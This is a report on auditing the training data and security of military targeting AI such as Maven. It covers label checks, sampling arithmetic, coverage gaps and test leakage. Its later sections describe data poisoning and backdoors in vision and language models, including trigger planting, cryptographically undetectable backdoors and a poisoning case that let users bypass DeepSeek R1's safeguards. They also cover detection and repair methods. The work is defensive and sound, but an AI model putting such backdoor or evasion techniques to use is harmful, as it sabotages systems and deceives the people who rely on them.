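An auditor needs to know which sensor recorded each item, where and when it was recorded, and who labelled it. Without this information, nobody can tell whether a thousand pictures of launchers show a thousand different launchers or repeatedly show the ones at a single parade.

Having a data item does not always include the right to use it as planned. A unit may hold drone video lawfully but have no permission to give it to a contractor. A supplier may own the labels and refuse to let the buyer use them with another company's model. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist for responsible AI (RAI), lists usage rights, permissions and access for model auditing among the issues to settle with suppliers.

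The labels must also be accurate. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent. Some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of companies with varying success, and Manson says labelling problems persist.

Even a set with perfect labels can mislead a model if its coverage is poor. Suppose the lorry model learned from 4,000 pictures of rocket launchers and 50,000 of ordinary lorries, none of them carrying pipes. Long parallel tubes would appear only in the launcher pictures, so the model could learn to treat tubes as a sign of a launcher. The set would lack the right negative examples, meaning pictures of things that look like the target but aren't. Pierson (2026), NGA's former director for analysis, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that these often matter as much as pictures of the target.

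Duplicates make coverage look better than it is. At 30 frames a second, 34 seconds of video yield more than 1,000 pictures of the same lorry. Duplicates also undermine the separation of test data from training data. Suppose engineers have 20 clips, each showing a different lorry, and cut each clip into 500 frames. If they set aside a random fifth of the frames for testing, about 100 frames from every clip will end up in the test set and about 400 in the training set. A model that has only memorised the 20 lorries could get a nearly perfect score. Engineers can avoid this by setting aside whole clips, or preferably all the footage from particular places and dates. Pomales (2025), in slides from the research organisation MITRE, advises developers to reserve key data.

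### The tools and their costs

The simplest tool is a datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposed that the makers of every data set answer a standard list of questions about why and how they collected it, who labelled it and which uses it suits. Pomales recommends similar "data cards", which developers update as they work. Writing a datasheet may take only a few days while the people who built the data set are still available. It can reveal gaps they know about, such as a lack of winter images, but not mistakes they have not noticed.

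In 2024 NGA began a related pilot programme to accredit computer vision models (DefenseScoop, 2024). It has since accredited two, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk. The criteria cover accuracy, reliability and security compliance. These are properties of the model, so a model could perhaps meet them even if no one had sampled its training labels.

Lineage records are more detailed than a datasheet. They show where each image and its label came from and list every model version trained on it. Suppose a labelling company spent one month telling its staff to mark any vehicle with tubes as a launcher. The unit could use lineage records to find all the images labelled that month and every model trained on them, instead of having to recheck the whole data set.

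Software can easily record lineage from the start, but reconstructing it later may be impossible. Maven's team found several years of old drone video in cupboards and could not integrate it with current systems. The hard drives on P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after every mission, according to *Point, click, destroy*. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes plans for a common platform to manage labels, models and detections, which would make lineage easier to record.

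To find wrong labels, a second person relabels a sample of images without seeing the original answers, and an expert settles the disagreements. If each person gets 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 18% of images and agree on a wrong answer for about 1%. But if both follow the same bad instruction about how to label tubes, they will make the same mistake and relabelling won't reveal it.

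Auditing labels mainly takes people's time, so software can help by flagging labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) did this with ten widely used test sets and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Human checkers confirmed only about half of the flagged errors, so the software could narrow the search but not replace the checkers.

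A coverage check counts the images for each combination of conditions in which the force plans to use the model. With 20 types of object, 5 kinds of terrain, 4 kinds of weather, 3 sensors and 3 viewing angles, there are 3,600 combinations. A million images would average 278 per combination, but most of them might show vehicles in the desert on clear days, leaving hundreds of combinations with no images. The count is quick if every image is already labelled with these details. It can't reveal a gap in a condition that nobody thought to list, such as tanks that have lost their turrets.

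Training-data attribution starts from one output and looks for the training examples that most affected it. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and measure the change:

influence of example i = score with i in the training set − score without i

If retraining the model without a certain picture lowered the lorry's score from 0.91 to 0.88, that picture's influence would be 0.03. Testing a million pictures this way would take one machine 114 years at an hour per retraining. To avoid this retraining, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates each picture's influence mathematically. Such estimates can be unreliable for deep neural networks. Even actual retraining can miss the influence of duplicated pictures, because removing one of two identical copies may change nothing.

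Attribution is most useful for choosing which images to examine. If 30 of the 50 images that most influenced the lorry's score showed launchers under nets with only their tubes visible, engineers could add images of lorries with pipes, retrain the model and see whether the error disappeared. Attribution can't identify an image missing from the set, even when its absence caused the error.

### How many records to check

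Suppose a share p of the records is bad. A randomly chosen record is good with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record, the auditor needs this probability to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

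| Share of bad records | Records to check | Approximation 3/p | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 | 500 hours |

The sample size an auditor needs hardly depends on the size of the data set, as long as the data set is much larger than the sample. An auditor who checks 299 randomly chosen records and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the records are bad. In a set of five million images, almost 50,000 could still be bad.

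This assumes that the auditor recognises every bad record. If the auditor recognises only 60% of them, then in a set with 1% bad records, only 0.6% of the records are ones the auditor would identify as bad, and the required sample grows from 299 to 498. Finding one bad record also gives the auditor little idea of how many there are. To estimate their share, the auditor might check 1,000 records. If 30 were bad, the true share would probably be between 2% and 4%.

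### Why random samples miss ambulances

Random sampling works well for common errors, such as a labelling company mislabelling 3% of lorries, but badly for rare kinds of object, which may matter most. Suppose a set of a million images includes 200 ambulances, 40 of which are labelled "military truck". One ambulance in five is mislabelled, but these errors affect only 0.004% of the set. A random sample of 299 images would have about a 1% chance of including any of the mislabelled ones. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check about 75,000 images.

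If the auditor could sample only from pictures of ambulances, 14 would be enough, but those pictures are hard to find. Searching for the label "ambulance" brings up the 160 correct ones and none of the 40 errors, which are labeled "military truck". The auditor needs to find ambulances without relying on the labels, for example by checking images taken outside known hospitals or searching for pictures that resemble confirmed ambulances.

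Schools are harder to check because a school may look like any other building from above. The school in Minab had once been part of a military base. An auditor could take the locations of schools from public maps, find the training images of those places and check each label. This would still miss unmapped schools, and if the set contained no images of schools that resemble barracks, sampling would not find any. The auditor should therefore check every image in some classes, chosen by the harm an error could cause, even if those classes contain few images.

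### Difficulties with military data

Developers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians and streetlights when they need them, but pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get, especially from several angles. Researchers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic data, images or video generated from real examples. An audit should record which images are synthetic and check that the final test uses real ones, because synthetic images may reflect their designers' wrong assumptions about how a missile looks in the field.

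Secrecy makes the existing images harder to use. Pierson writes that relevant imagery is scattered across organisations and levels of classification, and that the rules routinely prevent developers from seeing the data they need to retrain models. The same barriers could hide flaws from an auditor. If one office holds the training images, another holds the test images, and nobody is allowed to see both, nobody can check whether the two sets overlap.

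Many labels also lack ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what was there. A label on a vehicle deep in enemy territory may be one analyst's judgement of a tiny object. Vice Admiral Whitworth of NGA told The Cipher Brief that the object to identify takes up about 0.02% of the field of view, whereas a traveller's face fills about 80% of the picture at an automated border check. Targeting can also require finer distinctions than general analysis, such as telling a T-72 tank from a T-90.

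Relabelling can show whether analysts agree with one another but not whether they are right. Ground photographs or captured equipment can confirm some labels, and auditors should record which ones have such support. They should not assume that the error rate among confirmed labels applies to the rest, because vehicles that were later photographed or captured may have been easier to identify.

Camouflage changes what the model has to recognise. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, said in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. However, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye, though it adds that target recognition needs a continuous supply of new data as the enemy adapts.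 The two accounts may describe different software or different times. In either case, a data set that passes an audit in March may be out of date by June. Pierson complains that approval procedures freeze models, but each retraining also changes the data that an auditor has approved. An auditor could keep up by checking only the new images in full and then repeating the tests on the whole model.

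New theatres of war cause similar problems. Maven's early algorithms were trained largely on desert footage. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background mostly green, their accuracy fell to 30% or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine, they could not recognise objects in snow or distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. The US military collected satellite images of Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv, and suppliers used them to retrain the algorithms. Detection scores recovered, but this took time. A coverage check on the new images would also have been worthwhile, because images of tanks lined up on a road show many tanks in the open and few hidden among trees.

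### Commercial models with closed training data

Armed forces can at least access their own image collections, but they usually cannot access the training data of commercial language models. CSIS notes that these models learn from web text, books, code and other sources. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the models lack the traceability that military systems require. Buyers cannot trace the data or the work of the many people who prepared it and rated the models' answers during training. Khlaaf and colleagues worry mainly about sabotage, but the lack of traceability also prevents ordinary quality checks.

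In Airwars's fictional strike, for example, software translated a message in a dialect the analyst did not speak. Before relying on a language model for that job, a force would want to know how much text in the dialect its training data contained, and whether any of that text came with reliable translations. The supplier might refuse to say or not know.

Suppliers may keep their training data closed because they regard the selection as a trade secret or because some of the material is subject to copyright disputes. They could still answer narrower questions, such as how many documents are in a given language or whether the data contains the buyer's test questions. However, sending a classified test question to a supplier reveals it. The buyer could send a hash instead, but the supplier could then find only exact copies.

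Without the supplier's help, a force can still audit any data it adds to adapt the model. It can also test the model with new questions written from its own unpublished reports, which are unlikely to be in the training data. The results show how well the model answers those questions, but not which other subjects the training data covered badly.

Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that governments assess whether they can build military-only foundation models without commercial sources. An auditor with the right clearance could then inspect the training data. The authors concede that such models would still make errors. A military that adapted a commercial model instead would depend on that model's closed training data. Building a separate model would require a vast amount of text, which is probably a bigger obstacle for language than for images of vehicles.

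### Published accuracy figures

The best-known comparison appears in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which Air Force Times also carried. It cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. *Operationalizing Project Maven* (Trajectory Magazine) and *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, describe Maven's early performance.

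| System and conditions | Date | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, a week into its first combat trials | Late 2017 | About 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine |
| Maven, early use by special forces | From 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Air Force model, new sensor angle | 2021 | About 25% right, with 90% confidence | *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* |
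| Maven in Ukraine, before retraining | 2022 | Detection scores of 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Maven overall, compared with analysts | Published 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for analysts | Air Force Times |
| Maven in bad weather or poor visibility | Published 2024 | Below 30% | Air Force Times |

The two early results look contradictory, but both could be true if "accuracy" meant the share of objects found. Software can find most of the vehicles even if most of its alarms are false.

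The gap between 60% and 84% is also hard to interpret without knowing which objects and how many images the comparison used. Manson says the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Team members also objected to the comparison because software can search far more ground than any analyst, and a person is meant to check its findings. The 60% figure does not show how well the software and an analyst perform together.

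*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, analysts would have to dismiss 200 incorrect detections for a town of 20 square kilometres.

The Air Force result also shows that confidence scores can mislead operators, who would normally use them to decide which detections to trust. Had the scores been right, about 90 of every 100 answers would have been correct, not 25. A threshold of 0.80, like the one in the lorry case, would probably have filtered out few of the errors. Both the angle and the number of missiles had changed, so the result doesn't show which change caused more of the errors.

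No accuracy figure for the version of Maven used against Iran appears to be public. NGA describes Maven's accuracy as high. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that its latency, a measure of speed, had improved by 80% in a year. Manson said in 2026 that the accuracy of ship detection was still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data. Outsiders can do little to check these claims because Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, according to Kraus. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, said the government would not tell the public whether such systems work at all.

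### Whether performance tests make data audits unnecessary

Testing the finished model may seem simpler than auditing its training data. Commanders care about how often the model is wrong, and a test measures that directly, while a clean data set can still produce a poor model. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already provides procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems.

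Auditors must check at least the test set, because its flaws distort a model's measured accuracy. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores only 95%, while a model that has learned the same errors from its training data scores 100%. If the test images come from the same video clips as the training images, the score will be too high. Auditing the test set is feasible, because two people who each spend a minute on every image could check 5,000 images in about 167 person-hours.

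Tests also give weak evidence about rare objects. If testers have only 40 pictures of ambulances and the model labels all of them correctly, its true error rate for ambulances could still be as high as 7% by the sampling formula. Testers would need 299 pictures without an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. When so few pictures exist, it helps to know whether the training set contained any ambulances and whether they were labeled correctly.

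A coverage check also helps testers decide which conditions to test next. If the training set contains few jungle images, for example, they could test the model on jungle scenes. If the model fails, engineers need the training data and its lineage to decide whether to correct labels, collect new images or remove duplicates.

A force with limited staff should check its test data in full. For the training data, it can keep lineage records, check coverage, examine the most dangerous classes closely and sample the rest. Neither this partial audit nor an ordinary performance test is likely to catch deliberate corruption, because an attacker can alter only a few records and cause errors only on inputs that testers would not think to try.

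## Detecting poisoned data and hidden backdoors

Ordinary errors in training data usually show up in a good test. If a labelling company mislabels many lorries, for example, the model makes mistakes on lorries, and testers can count them. Data poisoning is harder to detect because an attacker plants or alters training examples to make the model misbehave, and picks changes that don't lower its test score.

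The attacker can target a class so rare that it hardly affects the average score, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Suppose someone trained the lorry model to label any vehicle with a certain pattern on its roof as a bus. The test images don't contain the pattern, so the model could score as well on them as one without the backdoor. The enemy could then paint the pattern on any launcher it wanted the model to label as a bus.

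### Forty-eight wrong labels

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) attacked a rare class in a model that identifies vehicles by sound. The dataset held about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, 84% of them cars and just under 3% trucks. Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the records, to "car" and trained the model three times. On average, the poisoned models classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before the attack.

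If a class makes up a share β of the test data, misclassifying all of it can lower overall accuracy by at most β. An attack on the truck class can therefore lower accuracy by no more than about 2.7 percentage points, which Dahme considers too little to stand out from the normal variation between training runs.

A separate score for each class would expose the failure that Dahme calls "undetectable", as Dahme's own comparison of defences shows. A label audit would probably find it too. An auditor who listened to about 600 random recordings would, by the sampling rule, have a 95% chance of hearing at least one truck labelled as a car.

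The experiment used one small model and only about 182 trucks for training, so the 48 changed labels were more than a quarter of them. The results at higher poisoning rates are doubtful, because the largest attack supposedly changed 192 truck labels, more than the training set contained. The unchanged overall accuracy is also odd, because missing nearly every truck should have lowered it by about 2.6 points, unless the clean model already got many trucks wrong. The limit of β is still arithmetically sound, and it applies equally to ambulances in a set of satellite images.

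Dahme also tried to plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to the altered recordings. The model then misclassified about 95% of trucks whether or not the trigger was present, probably because it had too few correctly labelled trucks left to learn from. To keep a backdoor hidden, an attacker has to leave enough correctly labelled examples for the model to behave normally without the trigger.

### 250 documents

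A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted such backdoors in language models (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be a vast amount of text for a large model. The team instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

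The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. This worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which may be why the extra clean text did not protect them. When the team poisoned the later stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

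The figure of 250 is not a universal threshold. A subtle behaviour, such as underestimating one country's missiles in every summary, may take more examples to teach than a simple one like writing gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that developers give commercial models to make them safe.

For an auditor, a fixed number of poisoned documents is worse than a fixed percentage. Assume a corpus of 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. The sampling rule from the audit of training data then gives

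p = 250 / 100,000,000 = 0.0000025, so n ≈ 3/p = 1,200,000

The auditor would have to read about 1.2 million documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. At a minute each, that would take 20,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work for one person. If the corpus grew to a billion documents and the attacker still needed only 250, the auditor would have to read 12 million, whereas a sample used to find ordinary errors hardly needs to grow with the data set.

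### What a proof of undetectability covers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a company training a model for a customer can plant an undetectable backdoor in it. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell this model from one trained honestly. The proofs do not cover outsiders who slip documents into the training data. Like much of cryptography, they assume that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems.

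One of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions works for any model, but only against an auditor who can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot examine the model's internals. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the key can produce. If one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the check overrides the model's normal answer. An auditor without the key cannot practically produce a valid signature, so every test gives the same answer as the original model would. An auditor who can examine the internals might find the check, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it.

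Their other construction hides a backdoor even from an auditor who has the whole model and all its training data. The company trains the model exactly as agreed, but starts from numbers that look random but conceal the key. To tell them from truly random numbers, the auditor would have to solve one of the hard problems. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose random numbers stay fixed during training. In the deep networks that recognise vehicles, training changes those numbers, and the paper leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive.

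The proofs rule out a universal test that could certify any model from any supplier as clean. A particular backdoor may still be detectable, because the attacker may have planted it clumsily or had no control over the training. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can already find traces of them.

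The altered input also has to reach the model intact. In the paper's main example, a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and an applicant can type in exact figures. A lorry driver cannot set the exact pixel values in an enemy drone's image, because light, angle and compression all change them. The paper mentions that error-correcting codes could make a trigger less fragile, but it includes no test with a camera.

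*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains why poisoning gives an attacker less power than controlling the training. Suppose the attacker can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the attack works, the training procedure has learned from those examples the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

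Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples of the trigger. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was designed to be hard, both sides' accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

The defender in this argument needs the model's weights and a representative set of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor. An armed force is unlikely to have the triggering inputs before an attack. It may have them afterwards if its audit trail includes the images, since those showing a series of missed launchers with the same roof pattern would serve as examples.

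### Signing and filtering the data

The earliest defence is to control where the data come from and detect later changes. Dahme proposes hashing each recording with its label and signing a combined hash of the whole set, so that the training program won't start if anyone changes a label afterwards. Like a hash chain, this can't reveal entries that were false from the start, so a second labeller from a different company would be a better defence against a dishonest one.

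Signing works better for a force's own drone images than for text from the web. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, note that some large public data sets are spread over many websites, and that a new owner of one site could replace the data it hosts. Stored hashes would reveal the change.

Filtering removes suspicious items before training, and it doesn't have to catch everything. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the 250 poisoned documents and mistakenly removes 0.1% of the 100 million clean ones. Losing about 100,000 harmless documents hardly matters to the developer, and nobody has to read them. Only 25 poisoned documents remain, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. However, an attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 documents, and 250 would get through.

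Filters also depend on poisoned items looking unusual. Reese and colleagues describe research in which an image classifier was poisoned even though no single training example looked suspicious. In another study they cite, simple anomaly detection failed to stop an attack that used poisoned ratings of a language model's answers.

### Inspecting the trained model

A force that buys a finished model may never see its training data, so it has to examine the model itself. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to find ways of doing this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and other testers built sets of clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted detectors, which the testers ran on models the teams had never seen.

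The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that makes the model give a particular answer. Trigger inversion needs far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially for larger models.

The programme mainly reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. An AUC of 0.95 doesn't mean that a detector finds 95% of backdoors, because the share it finds depends on how many false alarms the user accepts. One team's weight analysis produced these results:

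| Task of the inspected models | AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), two rounds | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| Language processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |

Object detection is the closest of these tasks to finding launchers in drone images, and it had the second-lowest result.

In the official test of detectors for large language models, the best entries from four teams scored a perfect 1.0 on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker triggers lowered the AUC of a typical detector by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker might accept an unreliable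 trigger, because if 50 launchers carried a pattern that worked half the time, about 25 of them would escape.

Most of the detectors also had an advantage that a real buyer would lack, because the testers had given the teams sample models built the same way as those in the test. Detectors that worked for one kind of model often failed on another. They also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger, so the force would want to fix either one. An investigator would still need to tell them apart, because only a planted trigger means that someone sabotaged the model.

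In more recent experiments, Kaneko tested trigger inversion starting from only the backdoored model. An existing method usually found enough examples to reconstruct the trigger rule with 95% accuracy when the rule required up to eight separate pieces of text to appear together. Most attempts failed when the rule required ten pieces. A buyer would face a harder task, because the method searched for inputs that produced the backdoor's known output, which a buyer would not know.

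### Retraining and monitoring in use

If inspectors find a backdoor or cannot rule one out, engineers can train the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that this slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier training.

Retraining can also fail to remove a backdoor. In research that Reese and colleagues summarise, backdoors survived standard safety training, and training on hostile prompts sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger better. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a malicious trainer can rewrite a network so that the usual kind of further training leaves it unchanged.

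TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the proportional fall in the trigger's success rate by the share of normal performance that remained. A repair that cut the success rate from 100% to 20% and preserved 90% of the model's accuracy would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Reese and colleagues reproduce the leaderboard for language models, on which the best entry scored 0.52. They regard complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem.

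The last defence is to monitor the model in use. One TrojAI team built a program that compares a model's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images and rejects images that look manipulated. In tests on classifiers of street signs, this cut the trigger's success rate to 20%, while backdoored models still classified 84% of clean images correctly. A version that corrected the internal activity instead of rejecting the image cut the trigger's success rate to 7%, with 96% of clean images classified correctly. In a separate comparison, the trigger succeeded 18% of the time when the reference images resembled those the model saw in use and 29% when they did not. A force that moved its drones to a new theatre would therefore need new reference images.

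A targeting platform could also check the vision model's output against another sensor. If radar showed a large vehicle where the vision model reported none, the platform could alert an analyst, and an attacker would have to deceive both. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on sabotaged AI, recommends real-time monitoring because people may never be certain that a model is clean.

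### How real the threat is to armed forces

All the measured attacks described so far took place in research settings. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". When they ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They do report simpler attacks, in which criminals have uploaded model files containing malicious code, spammers have tried to shift what Gmail's filter treats as spam, and an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model.

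Banerjee and Aarne claim that attacks on the integrity of AI models "are already occurring in the wild". In their example, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025. The text became part of the training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and later allowed users to bypass the model's safeguards. The case suggests that one person can poison a major commercial model, although Banerjee and Aarne rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote. Pliny's attack was a demonstration on a civilian model, so it provides little evidence about whether states are doing the same to armed forces.

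There appears to be no public evidence of a poisoned or backdoored model in a military system. Banerjee and Aarne mention autonomous weapons that avoid targets with specific visual markers, but only as a possibility. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because an armed force that found a backdoor would probably keep it secret. If nobody found the backdoor, the failures it caused would look like ordinary errors. If the lorry model had missed a real launcher, investigators would probably have suspected netting or bad light before sabotage.

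An enemy arguably has easier options than a backdoor, which has to enter the right training set, survive later retraining and respond to a trigger seen through a camera, perhaps years later. Camouflage nets work immediately, and in Ukraine camouflage reportedly defeats much automatic targeting. Decoys, false entries on public maps and network break-ins don't require influence over training either.

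Banerjee and Aarne partly agree with the sceptics. They think states are unlikely to sabotage AI models at current levels of capability, partly because AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development. They mean attacks that make a model less capable, not backdoors. That reason is also weaker for targeting, since US forces already use Maven to choose targets in a war.

Unlike a net, a backdoor can affect every unit that uses the poisoned model, and the enemy chooses when to show the trigger. Armed forces give outsiders opportunities to plant a backdoor when they hire companies to label images or buy language models with closed training data. An insider at such a company could do so without breaking in. Some writers on military AI propose poisoning the systems of their country's adversaries, which gives every state a reason to expect that others will try to poison its systems.

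Given how uncertain the threat is, a force should pay first for defences that are worth having even without an attack, because they also catch ordinary errors. These are separate accuracy figures for each class, a second labeller from another company, signed data, and test images that the supplier has never seen. Searching a model's weights for backdoors costs more and makes most sense for models trained by outside suppliers, though finding nothing doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

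## Evaluating the cybersecurity of the whole system

An enemy who can log in to a targeting platform can change the image the model receives or the label the analyst reads, which is easier than putting a backdoor in the model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, names break-ins as the most likely threat to an AI component, because they can reach its data, model, software or output. According to the study, familiar threats such as flawed code and dishonest insiders often outweigh the attacks researchers have designed specifically for AI.

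### What surrounds a model

Security specialists use the term "attack surface" for all the points where an attacker can enter a system, affect it or take data from it. In the lorry case, the model file is only one of them:

| Part | Its job in the lorry case | What an intruder could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Carries images and positions from the drone to the model | Swap an image or attach the wrong place to it |
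| Accounts and permissions | Determine who can read, edit and approve what | Act in the name of a technician or commander |
| Third-party code | Provides maps, translation and image viewing | Use a flaw in one program to reach others |
| Update channel | Delivers new versions from the supplier | Send altered software to every unit |
| Model file | Holds the weights of the vision model | Replace the model with another |
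| Logs | Record what people and programs did | Remove the traces of any of these changes |

An outsider can also do damage without breaking in. The National Academies' committee mentions disguised vehicles and model inversion, in which someone sends a model many inputs and works out from the outputs what its training data contained. An attack developed on a freely available model may also work on a similar military one. Intruders can also interfere with the tests, for example by removing the images that would have exposed a weakness, so that the model passes and the weakness goes unnoticed.

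### One stolen account

Suppose the lorry model has no backdoor and makes no mistake. A drone photographs a real rocket launcher 30 kilometres north of the road where the lorry with the pipes stands. A contractor's technician maintains the image feed and has an account that can correct positions, because cameras sometimes report them wrongly. The same account can edit the log, because the technician also clears old entries when the disk fills up. An intruder steals the account and replaces the launcher's position with the lorry's.

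The model correctly labels the image "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.94. The analyst studies the image and agrees. The commander approves a missile strike on the position shown on the screen, and the missile hits the lorry. The intruder then deletes the correction from the log and recalculates the hash chain, so that the image seems to have arrived with the lorry's position already attached. An investigator who runs the image through the model again gets the same score, finds the hash chain intact and will probably attribute the error to the camera.

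This would be much harder to hide under a separation of duties, in which no single person or account can both make a change and conceal it. The technician's account could add log entries but not alter or delete them. Headquarters would hold a recent hash, which the recalculated chain would no longer match. The unit that flew the drone would keep the flight log and have to approve each correction to a position. An auditor independent of both the unit and the contractor could then compare the two logs and see that the drone had been 30 kilometres from the lorry when it took the picture.

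This protection fails if one administrator can create accounts for everyone involved. Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance each year of stealing any given account. If hiding the false position takes two unrelated accounts, the chance of stealing both is 0.25%. If the same administrator controls both, the chance is at least 5%, because stealing the administrator's account is enough. A small unit at the front can't spare people for all these roles, so dividing them between organisations is more practical.

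### The Army's memo on NGC2

A US Army prototype reportedly gave accounts too much access and kept no reliable record of their use. The prototype was for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects commanders with soldiers, sensors and vehicles. In 2025, Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build it with Palantir, Microsoft and others. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk", according to a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

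Chiulli wrote of the early NGC2 prototype, "We cannot control who sees what." Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the platform did not log what they did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One contained 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes Chiulli describing "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

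Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the concerns had already been dealt with in normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This could be true even if the memo was right, since Chiulli's complaints concerned the prototype as a whole and other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army rank and reduce its security problems.

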